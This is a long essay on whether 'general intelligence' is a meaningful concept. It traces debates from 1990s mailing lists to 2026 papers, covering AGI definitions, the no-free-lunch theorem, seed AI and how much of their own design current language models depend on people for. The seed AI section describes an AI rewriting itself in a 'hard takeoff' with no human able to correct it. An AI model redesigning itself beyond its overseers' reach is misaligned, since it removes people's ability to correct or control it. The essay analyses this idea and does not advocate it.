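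Yudkowsky has not turned any of this into a formal theory. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* answers "Yes" but says no mature formal theory of generality exists. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only the rough idea that a more general system can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They say they can't quantify those environments and call this unsatisfying. They mention Legg and Hutter's formula only in a note.

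Their best illustration is of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the traffic and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. This is the 2002 idea in plainer language, since the map takes more effort to learn but then makes many other problems easier to solve.

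### Neural networks at scale

The development of AI since then has counted against Yudkowsky's forecast. Large language models are neural networks, one of his three examples of a merely generic method. Their developers design one fairly uniform arrangement of layers, repeat it many times and train it to predict the next word in text, much of it from the Internet. They don't build in a visual system, a level for concepts or separate machinery for finance and biology. The resulting models can still discuss both subjects, write programs and solve kinds of puzzle they have never seen. The same training process worked across many environments. Goertzel was right that web pages were good material to learn from, but he expected learning to start with databases, and the models started with language.

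Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of this. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he recalled telling people that adding more layers alone would not lead all the way to AGI. He said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this approach would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a talk the same year, he complained that nobody understood how such systems worked, and described their makers as nudging huge tables of numbers until they "inexplicably start working". This is quite an accurate description of a generic method that succeeded.

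Yudkowsky's distinction between generic and general has held up much better than his forecast. In 2002 he said that for a neural network to count as general, starting from it would have to make a wide range of problems much more tractable. A trained language model meets this condition, because a developer can adapt it to a new task with a few examples, or sometimes just an instruction. An untrained network doesn't, since it would need an enormous amount of data for the same task. On this reading, the training process is generic, and the trained model is general to the extent that it makes new problems easier. Evolution is a precedent, since Yudkowsky always held that it was a blind, generic process that produced human intelligence.

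Chess provides a small example. AlphaZero combines a neural network with tree search, two of the methods Yudkowsky had called generic. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it beat. Like Kasparov, it had learned which positions were worth examining, without anyone giving it the regularities. It also did far more computing for each position, so the caution about counting positions applies here too. Yudkowsky and Soares now describe the family of algorithms behind AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as "more general" than Deep Blue, because variants of them could play Go, chess and Atari games.

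The many-parts theory may also be partly right about what training produces. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of language models that detect when a sequence is repeating and predict that it will continue as before. When they disabled these components in small models, the models became much worse at learning from examples in their input. In this respect, induction heads resemble the heart more than a specialised hunting skill. But Yudkowsky was writing about AI design, and he told designers that they would have to work out such parts and how they fit together. If training produces the parts by itself, that advice would be wrong even if his description of the mind is correct.

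His defenders point out that he often attacked a bad argument for neural networks rather than the networks themselves. The argument was that they must become intelligent because they resemble the brain, and the 2002 paper says that early networks resembled an earthworm's brain at most. That defence is fair. The paper even accepts that neural networks can learn any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", and computing power has since grown enormously. But this doesn't excuse his message of 4 May, in which he rejected the idea of learning all environments in the same way.

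Yudkowsky's own concept of manageability plausibly explains what he missed. Predicting text rewards every small improvement. A model can gain a little by learning which letters are common, then more from spelling, grammar, common phrases and facts, and each step makes the next one easier to find. The Internet's sentences had the kind of structure he had looked for in its links and directories.

Goertzel's definition allowed for all this, because he had always said that generic methods lacked only resources. But his engineering judgement was no better than Yudkowsky's. In 2002 he was working on Novamente, whose modules people designed by hand, rather than on neural networks.

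## The view that no intelligence is general

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about which systems have general intelligence, but both assumed it existed. Other list members doubted this. In November 1999 someone on the Extropians list proposed hard-wiring every AI with rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, so that it would run inside a protective "sandbox". Harris (1999), in *AI*, objected that people who build a system for a task have to tell it what to do, not what to avoid, because there is "nothing that does everything and has to be constrained".

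Rob Harris, writing mainly about motives, thought people imagined an AI with unlimited options because they believed in their own free will. He remarked sarcastically that all these free people choose the same things, such as surviving and climbing the social hierarchy. He said evolving a program wouldn't help, because somebody has to write the rule for which versions reproduce, and needs a task in mind to write it. He saw no reason the result should be better than an ordinary program for that task.

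Yudkowsky replied "Hear, hear!" the same day, in the message that contains his complaint about the "general reasoning" fallacy. He agreed that no AI starts with a general set of motives that its makers must then restrain. But he defended seed AI, which Harris had dismissed as a mere analogy with the evolution of life.

Harris was right that a builder has to specify something, but wrong to suppose that a specified objective limits a system to a specified task. Language models learn a great many subjects from one narrow training objective. Their developers then train them further to act as assistants and to refuse certain requests, which is very close to constraining a system that does a bit of everything.

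### People as specialists

Some of the evidence against general intelligence came from the AGI group. In their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that human intelligence is "not all that general". Much of it deals with situations that people's ancestors often faced, such as social interaction, seeing and moving. They pointed out that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation.

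They named no study for this, but a standard problem shows the difficulty. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Asked how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill, many people say 95%. If they picture 1,000 people, they can see that one is ill and about 50 others test positive, so the answer is about one in 51, or 2%. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that replacing percentages with counts raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. In these problems, the use of counts may matter more than the social setting.

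How well people do on a logic puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s depends on its setting. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every D has a 3 on the back. Only about one person in ten correctly chooses D and 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students the same puzzle as a check on under-age drinking, with cards for a beer, a Coke, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About three quarters correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old. A reasoner that used only the logical form would find both versions equally easy.

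Goertzel and Pennachin also cited the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divides human intelligence into specialised components. They listed nine: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily, spatial, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself), naturalist and existential. They took him to mean that different people have especially effective mental machinery for different things. Gardner's theory is weaker evidence than the card puzzle, because it has little experimental support and scores in several of his areas tend to correlate, which is the pattern that the g factor describes.

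Even so, Goertzel and Pennachin held that human intelligence is general "in principle". Outside the areas that evolution prepared them for, people can fall back on "cumbersome and slow methods such as mathematics and computer programming". Someone with little social intuition but a talent for logic could still slowly work out why two friends have quarrelled. Deep Blue had no such fallback for a task like diagnosing a disease. The psychological evidence that people learn some things far more easily than others is therefore compatible with their being able to learn a great many things.

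The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in 2017. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a person's in being human, and asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky granted that the part of the brain that controls movement might be permanently fitted to a human body. But he expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He wrote that people can walk on the Moon, and octopuses can't, because people solve a much more general problem.

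On the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Soares make the same comparison with a falcon, which can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale, which can dive miles deep. Each would die in the other's environment, but people have outdone both in metal vehicles they designed.

### Do abilities get in each other's way?

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds change so fast that they are poor at long-term planning. She expects similar limits in machines and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan".

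If Gopnik is right about the conflict, no single mind can be best at everything at once. But minds can still differ in how much they can learn, and she makes roughly this comparison when she calls children flexible. A system with several parts may also avoid the conflict, since one part could learn quickly while another kept a plan steady.

The same article includes evidence for generality from another sceptic, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan. He points out that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which hardly anyone could have imagined a few centuries ago. He concludes that intelligence tests reflect the culture of their time. But children's brains can't have evolved much in a few centuries, so children back then must have been able to learn subjects that didn't yet exist.

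Members of the Extropians list had already discussed whether specialisation and flexibility conflict. In May 2001 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist on the list, addressed the question using the "bias–variance dilemma" from the theory of learning. Bias here means the assumptions built into a learner, and variance means how much its conclusions depend on the particular examples it saw. Suppose a program assumes that house prices rise in a straight line with floor area. It can learn to value houses from a dozen sales, but it will always be wrong about a town where tiny flats by the harbour cost the most. A program without that assumption could learn the town's prices but might need thousands of sales to do so.

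Yudkowsky had written the previous July that there is "*no* tradeoff between specificity and adaptability", because adaptability results from specificity. Both men can be right, because Sandberg described a single learner with a limited number of examples, while Yudkowsky had in mind a brain with many specialised parts. A person with sharp eyes, a good memory for faces and a gift for languages can learn more trades than someone with only one of these abilities, although each is specialised.

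Three days after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Hanson (1997) added an economic argument in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* He accepted that software would one day be as general as people but wondered how long the cost would delay it. Versatile programs run more slowly and cost more to write and maintain. The benefit might be small, because plenty of people can already do many things but have jobs that let them do only one. Hanson thought that if people kept the general work and computers took the routine tasks, the boundary between them might move slowly.

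The science fiction writer Damien Broderick replied the next day that every human needs between seven and 35 years to absorb the tacit knowledge required to function, whereas an AI's makers would have to assemble that knowledge only once and could then copy it. Large language models have since supported Broderick's reply more than the argument he was answering. Training one is expensive, but lawyers, programmers and students can all use the same model, which spreads the cost among them.

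### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He said people seem general to themselves, but "it's simply an illusion". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Two months later LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality in human terms and then, circularly, treat humanity as the model of it.

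The argument begins with the wide range of things an ordinary educated person can do. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as walking and seeing. These tasks feel simple to people but are much harder for computers than chess, which people find difficult. An ordinary person who tries to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven soon reaches the limits of their abilities.

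Goldfeder and colleagues reject the argument that people are general because they can train for any task. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, who has specialised in chess about as far as a person can. Programs that aren't especially difficult to write still play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals can do things people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

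The Carlsen example is about how well people can do one thing, whereas generality is about how many things they can learn. Goertzel had measured these separately in 2010. A chess program beats Carlsen at chess, but Carlsen can also learn to cook, drive and speak another language. Hassabis similarly replied that it was amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

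Hassabis's other argument is weaker. He said that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can therefore handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Simple arithmetic supports them. A rule that answers yes or no on the basis of 100 yes-or-no facts can give either answer for each of the 2^100 combinations of those facts. Most such rules would take about 10^30 bits to write down, far more than any brain could store.

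A similar exchange took place on the Extropians list in October 2002. Lee Corbin suggested that most adults are "universally intelligent", meaning that they could understand anything given enough time. Yudkowsky answered that in this sense a simple processor with infinite memory is universally intelligent too, because it can simulate a mind that understands. A person with endless paper could carry out the steps of such a simulation without ever grasping what it was about. This standard would count even a pocket calculator's processor as general, given enough memory and the right program, so it doesn't help to distinguish people from chess programs.

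Goldfeder and colleagues then judge existing definitions of AGI by whether they are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They consider Chollet's inconsistent, because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". They say OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, can't be assessed without an ever-growing set of tests.

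The first two verdicts treat "general" as if it meant "total". Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, and it can be useful even if no agent succeeds everywhere. Chollet's qualification is no more contradictory than the title of a general practitioner, who can't treat every illness but treats many more kinds than a heart surgeon does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can't learn everything and that generality comes in degrees, but they still call a person "immensely more general" than Deep Blue. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this usage as a contradiction in terms, but the AGI group had never asked for a system that could do everything.

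Goldfeder and colleagues make a better, practical argument that generality requires trade-offs when resources are limited, a point Voss had already conceded. Training on several tasks helps when they have a common structure, but otherwise it can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the system worse at another. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its makers designed and trained it for that task. Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect a system that also folds laundry to predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does, unless it has specialised parts.

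Yudkowsky's 2002 theory described a general mind with specialised parts, and many current language models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite such models as support for specialisation, but seen from outside, each model is still one system that handles many subjects. AlphaFold needed people to notice the problem, design the network and collect the data. A machine that could do these things for one science after another would be a good candidate for AGI, even if every program it produced was narrow.

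In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills, so the system doesn't have to be good at everything when it is switched on.

SAI keeps most of the older definition. Like Voss, Goldfeder and colleagues judge a system by what it can learn, and they want it to learn largely without labelled examples. They object to the word "general" but still require breadth, and their "any task humans can do" is far broader than "many domains". SAI mainly adds a superhuman standard and an emphasis on speed. Goldfeder and colleagues are less strict than Voss about help from people, since they let engineers combine specialist systems into larger ones.

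Their definition also has some of the faults they find in others. They say that benchmarks should not be tied to human performance, but they define SAI partly by its ability to exceed people. Someone also has to choose the new tasks used to measure how fast a system learns, so the problem of an ever-growing set of tests returns. And they leave "utility" undefined, although it determines which tasks outside the human range count.

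### No free lunch

Chollet wrote in 2017 that we know "for a fact" that there is no general intelligence, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the same result, which David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that no algorithm does better than any other if we average their performance uniformly over all possible problems of a given type.

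We can check this with three coin tosses. Of the eight possible sequences, two begin with two heads, HHH and HHT. If all eight count equally, someone who expects the run to continue and someone who expects it to break will each be right half the time. The same is true after a thousand heads, so a method can do better on some sequences only by doing worse on others.

The theorem is correct, but hardly anyone wants a system that does well on this average. The average gives equal weight to a world in which the sun has always risen but stops tomorrow and one in which it rises again. Most of the sequences it covers have no pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Nobody could learn to predict the others, so they don't help us compare learners.

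In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky compared several methods of predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by giving heads and tails equal probability and learns how often heads comes up. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next toss. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. A person can spot a repeating pattern such as HTTHTT, but neither of these methods can.

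The table simplifies his example by having each method guess the likelier side. It gives the percentage of correct guesses in the long run.

| Method | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTT repeating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 73 | 7 | 33 | 50 |
| Guess whichever side has come up more often | 73 | 93 | 67 | 50 |
| Do the same, but also look for repeating patterns | 73 | 93 | 100 | 50 |

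Each method does at least as well as the one above it in all four cases, and better in some, so we can call it more general. To cancel this advantage, we would have to add sequences on which learners do worse, such as one that repeats HTT a thousand times and then breaks the pattern as soon as somebody relies on it. The theorem gives these sequences the same weight as those in which the pattern continues. They are evidently less common in our world, or scientific induction wouldn't work. Yudkowsky pointed out that induction still works on the Moon, which is part of why people can work there too.

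Hutter, a co-author of the 2011 paper, gives a more formal version of this reply. If simpler problems get more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, some algorithms do better on average than others, so the no free lunch theorem's result no longer holds. The weighting favours structure in general rather than any particular subject. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the theorem makes general intelligence look futile only because it ignores how much structure the world has. However, the best algorithms in Hutter's proofs are incomputable, so the proofs don't show that anyone can build a good general learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) is closer to practice, arguing that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks' built-in preferences suit that structure well.

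The theorem does show that every learner needs assumptions. *There is No Free Lunch but the Starter is Cheap* (Thornton, 1999) reports that Wolpert himself took the theorems to show the importance of a learner's bias, not that effective generalisation is impossible. Hassabis likewise accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. An AGI's makers therefore can't avoid giving it some assumptions, even if they prepare it for no particular domain.

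The 2014 LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers sceptics a better argument. It calls the theorems "uninteresting" as they stand, since nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments rather than most of them. But it raises the possibility that a stronger result might be true, and that generalising is very hard even in a world with regularities. Goldfeder and colleagues give some reason to think so, because planning problems can require impossible amounts of computing in the worst case. The worst case may be rare, though, and the success of language models suggests that learning many subjects together is easier than most people expected in 2014.

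### Whose abilities count?

Even if some systems are more general than others, somebody has to decide which abilities to count. Harris (1999) wrote in *intelligent systems* that intelligence is "not an objectively observable entity that you can measure". He cited the Turing test, in which a person judges whether a machine is intelligent without measuring anything.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) develop a more careful version of this objection. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. People who define AGI must therefore decide what is worth doing well, but they often present this decision as technical.

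Several definitions of AGI count some human abilities and leave out others. OpenAI's covers economically valuable work, so a machine could satisfy it without being able to do anything that people do unpaid, such as caring for a parent. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that leave out physical tasks, without explaining why, while Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the "most important parts" of AGI. They admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and keeping to facts, but didn't explain why these abilities mattered less.

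Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question choices in defining intelligence that few people notice. Most definitions concern a single system, although groups of people solve problems that no individual could. Many, including Legg and Hutter's, treat intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals a system has. A definition could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, which might lead developers to build machines that challenge their instructions.

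The early definition is open to the same criticism. The people who proposed it usually gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving and mathematics as examples of domains, and rarely mentioned looking after a baby. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the name was "a pejorative", because it implied that everyone else's research was less meaningful. Some of that research, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

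Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such choices a flaw, but they want people to make them openly, which seems right. The choices don't make generality just a matter of opinion, though. Suppose one system can learn any office job but no nursing, and another can learn nursing but no office job. Which is more general depends on how much weight we give each kind of work. But a third system that can learn everything the other two can is more general than both, whatever the weights, as long as each kind of work counts for something.

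Their remedy is to involve the people AI will affect, for example through citizens' assemblies. They argue that publishing the choices isn't enough, because most people lack the technical knowledge to propose alternatives. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supply 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers. This is a good argument for wider participation when governments write a definition of AGI into law or pay for public tests of it. An assembly could reasonably insist that such a test include nursing as well as office work, but it would still need experiments to find out whether a system could learn either.

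## How much a programmer may supply

Suppose an AI system turns out to be a capable nurse. To judge whether it learned nursing without programmer supervision, we need to know what people did for it. They designed it, and they may also have built in knowledge, such as a table of drug doses, or chosen the data it learned from. They may have set its goals, scored its work, corrected it as it learned, and redesigned it when it learned badly. The early AGI developers allowed some of this, since someone has to design the system, but they set different limits.

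| What people supply | Voss | Goertzel | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design | Yes, including code for basic skills | Yes, including reasoning modules | Yes, including a plan for all the subsystems |
| Built-in knowledge | Only what the basic skills need | Yes, at least rules of reasoning | Yes, hand-coded concepts to begin with |
| Choice of data | As a help, but the system must be able to choose | Yes, a sequence of starting subjects | Yes, simple worlds to learn in |
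| Goals and feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction during learning | Yes, from teachers | Yes, from teachers | Yes, from programmers and later from teachers |
| Later redesign | People first, then the system | People, and in some designs the system | People first, then the system |

Voss required his system to do three simulated jobs without "task-specific programming or parameterization", so an engineer couldn't even adjust the learning rate between the security monitor and the maze. But he looked forward to machines with instant access to databases and expert systems. This is compatible with his objection to loading knowledge into a system, because a machine that looks up facts can still be a good learner, as a doctor who looks up a dose can.

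Goertzel was more accepting of hand-made components than Voss, who expected much work of this kind to be wasted. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin called Cyc's database useful but complained that its team had no systematic programme for creating an "autonomous, creative interactive intelligence". They seem to have objected more to the lack of a learning system than to the hand-entered facts.

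*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) makes a distinction that helps to sort these contributions, between a mind's architecture, which is limited in size, and its content, which is open-ended. For example, genes carry a limited amount of information for wiring up the hippocampus, a part of the brain that then encodes memories for a lifetime. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make an AI benevolent, but the distinction applies to any skill. A programmer can do an enormous amount of work on the architecture and still finish it one day, but work on the content never ends if people have to supply it for each new domain.

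A general learner can save labor without meeting the definition, as some invented figures show. Suppose narrow programs take five person-years each, and a general learner takes 1,000 person-years to design. If the learner needs no further programming, it saves labor after 200 domains. If each new domain takes another person-year of programming, it saves labor after 250. The learner would still be a good investment for a company with a thousand jobs to automate, but it would not be learning without programmer supervision.

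The condition can therefore be more or less strict. At a minimum, it rules out writing new code for each new task. A stricter version also rules out new training by the makers, and the strictest rules out any help from them once the system is running, including redesign.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to take over its own redesign. In his reply to Harris on 24 November 1999, he defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. Each redesign would make it more intelligent and so better at the next one, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. Harris asked what "understand" meant. Two days later Yudkowsky answered with a link to a section of his design notes on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

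The 1999 definition doesn't specify who writes the original code or how long people keep helping. LessWrong's later reference entry, *Seed AI*, adds that the system rewrites itself "without human intervention". Yudkowsky treated this independence as a goal for late in the project.

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), posted to the SL4 mailing list in August 2001, describes how Yudkowsky expected programmers to build the AI in his design document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI). The programmers first get the parts of the AI working separately, then make them all work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. They decide in advance what the thought will be, choose the ready-made symbols that go into it, and debug the system as the thought runs. They are not allowed to write special code for that one thought, so the machinery is general, but nothing about the result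 is spontaneous.

Yudkowsky's example is the concept of three. Programmers hand-code a symbol for "three billiard balls", which lets the AI recognise such a group and recall a typical one. They work up to three sets of four balls and other ways of perceiving quantity, such as counting, and then hand-code a symbol for "number". Next they delete the symbol for three and try to get the AI to form it again. At first they arrange every step, but later they only place the AI in a simulated world where the concept is obvious and useful. Finally the AI has to form "number" for itself, which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

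An AI that counts balls with a hand-coded concept may perform as well as one that formed the concept itself. Deleting the symbol for that concept is a good way to distinguish them, because only the second AI can replace it. The second AI therefore also has some chance of forming concepts that no programmer thought of.

The programmers would loosen the constraints on the AI's thoughts in the same gradual way. They would begin with fixed structures that have a few blanks to fill in, move on to sequences at the level of "See Spot run", and end with thoughts as free as grammatical sentences. Yudkowsky guessed that people could teach the AI tic-tac-toe while they were still supplying the symbols and the fill-in-the-blank structures, which would have been a lot of manual work for a very simple game.

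He divided the project into three stages. In the first, people build general intelligence, while the AI modifies itself only in unintelligent ways, as Eurisko did when its rules of thumb improved other rules of thumb. In the second, the AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, its skills are brought up to human level, and by then the work "begins to look more like teaching and less like programming".

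Yudkowsky acknowledged that this last stage might take more human input in total than the earlier ones, but he expected it to go faster because people could explain things to the AI instead of programming it. A system might therefore take more of its makers' time than before and still come closer to meeting the condition, which concerns only programming.

People would stop being needed only in a "hard takeoff", which Yudkowsky defined as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. He warned that a hard takeoff need not begin as soon as an AI starts changing its own code. Two months earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he had argued that cautious forecasters should assume self-enhancement is slow and requires human assistance. For safety, however, he thought designers should assume that the AI redesigns itself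 quickly with nobody there to correct it, because a design that is safe in that case should also be safe with people present.

### Learning, changing one's thinking and rewriting code

In February 2002 a correspondent described self-improvement and benevolence as applications to be programmed on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that they were components of a seed AI, and guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10%, and making the AI "Friendly" 10%. The guess shows that he did not regard self-improvement as a way to avoid building general intelligence.

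Yudkowsky wrote in *Levels of Organization* that once an AI system has any intelligence, however primitive, that intelligence becomes a tool for building the rest. People would plan all the subsystems together from the start, which evolution cannot do, and the result might at first be a complete but "imbecilic" mind.

Eight days after the 80% guess, he and Goertzel discussed what self-modification could mean. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Goertzel started with the human brain, whose basic learning mechanisms stay the same even as people acquire better methods of learning, such as using flash cards. He then imagined a brain that could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals, and a further step, a brain that could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something else.

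Yudkowsky called the human kind of self-improvement "weak" and equated it with learning. Human culture has grown this way, with each discovery making further discoveries easier while the brains that make them remain much the same. In "strong" self-improvement, the process that makes the improvements gets better too. Yudkowsky also distinguished deliberate changes to the contents of one's mind from deliberate changes to source code. He matched this distinction to Goertzel's two altered brains, but the fit is poor because a new neurotransmitter would change the brain's machinery, not its contents.

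Still, the distinction helps identify which part of a programmer's job an AI has taken over. An AI that learns which spare parts fit a lathe saves someone from entering those facts. If it detects that it is drawing conclusions from too few cases and gathers more, it has taken over some of the correction. If it rewrites the routine that draws the conclusions, it has taken over redesign. An AI could be excellent at learning facts but unable to redesign its own routines.

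Much like Yudkowsky's plan, Voss's had the system improve its own design only once it understood that design well enough, so neither man expected independence from programmers at the outset. A seed AI tested while it still relies on hand-coded concepts fails the condition, even if it would pass ten years later. It may also never get that far, as Voss's own company went back to writing rules when it had call centres to serve.

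### Present training methods

Developers of today's large language models put in very little knowledge by hand. They begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word of a text. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and nobody codes a symbol for "three". In this respect the models depend less on programmers than the AI that Yudkowsky planned in 2001.

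Developers do choose the text, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives an example that shows how much judgement this takes. The example illustrates the paper's test of AI systems as researchers, though the test didn't include this task. The researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, full of menus, cookie notices, spam and machine translations, and must select 500 million to train a small model. The pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and the final score counts all nine languages equally. If each language gets an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, the Zulu pages have to appear between four and five times. Repeating them may be worse than using more of another language, so the researcher must make a good guess or run an experiment.

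Voss attributes the intelligence in such choices to whoever makes them, so pretraining fails his requirement that a system select its own data. AI systems can now make the choices in a task like this one, but the model being trained still learns from whatever another model chooses for it.

Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model good answers and use people's judgements of which of two answers is better. None of the early definitions excluded such feedback, and less and less of it comes from people. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, a 2026 course page, text written by other models is now used at every step, from inventing questions to checking answers. Model-written examples have largely replaced human ones, while the results for preference judgements are mixed. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports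 that developers of this year's leading models widely use large models to teach smaller ones.

Goertzel and Pennachin had listed other intelligent systems among an AGI's proper teachers, so they could hardly object to a model replacing a human teacher. But a system taught this way still depends on its makers if they decide what it has to study and when.

Training environments are harder to reconcile with the condition. In an environment, the model attempts a task and a program checks the result, for example by running code the model wrote. Somebody has to build each environment. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that their eight test tasks, which resemble such environments, took an average of 30 hours each to design and implement. If a company builds an environment for bookkeeping because its model is bad at it, and then another for tax returns, it is preparing the model domain by domain, which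 resembles the work of the engineer who wrote rules for an expert system.

If training in a thousand environments also makes a model better at tasks outside them, the developers have improved its general ability and needn't repeat the work for each new task. Otherwise, they have given it a very large collection of narrow skills. Companies rarely publish a full list of what they trained on, so outsiders often can't tell whether a good performance comes from general ability or narrow skills.

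Ordinary reinforcement learning with automatic checks uses little more than whether an attempt passed or failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (January 2026) describes SDPO, a method that also uses details such as an error message and lets the model do more of the correction. After making an attempt, the model reads the feedback and recalculates how likely each piece of that attempt would be. Training then moves the model toward these recalculated probabilities. The model acts as its own teacher, so no stronger model or person has to mark its mistakes, but someone still has to set the task and provide the environment that reports the error.

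All of this happens before a customer uses the model. The customer can then explain a firm's filing system to it, or give it three examples of a properly completed form, and it will often do the rest correctly. The numbers that make up the model don't change. The customer needn't be a programmer, and nobody writes code for the task, so Voss's phrase "learned, not coded" fits. If the condition rules out only new code for each task, current systems meet it over a very wide range of tasks.

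This learning disappears with the conversation unless the system keeps a record. Many systems now do, and the AI researchers in TasteVal could keep notes between experiments. Notes preserve facts and instructions quite well. They are less suited to the kind of skill a person acquires through months of practice, because the system has to find the right notes and work from them every time.

Developers usually change the model itself by training it further, which can damage what it has already learned. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examined SDPO for teaching a model new things in succession. The method sped up specialisation in the new domain, but it didn't prevent forgetting, and training could collapse when the material was too unlike what the model had learned before. Somebody therefore has to decide when to train, compare the model before and after, and discard the bad versions. If the condition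 also rules out new training by the developers, current systems meet it for tasks that a user can explain or the system can work out on the spot, but generally not for skills that have to build up over a long time.

### AI systems as AI researchers

A language model's skills are stored in billions of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Redesigning such a system in Yudkowsky's sense would mean changing the training program or the data and then training a successor. AI researchers do this work, so tests of how well AI systems do AI research also show how much of the redesign still depends on people.

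TasteVal measures how well a system designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. To separate this from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles. The model under test is the "Researcher", which describes each experiment in words. A fixed "Coder", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The Researcher has 120 hours overall and can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 of them. It gets its score on a validation set, but its final result depends on a hidden test set.

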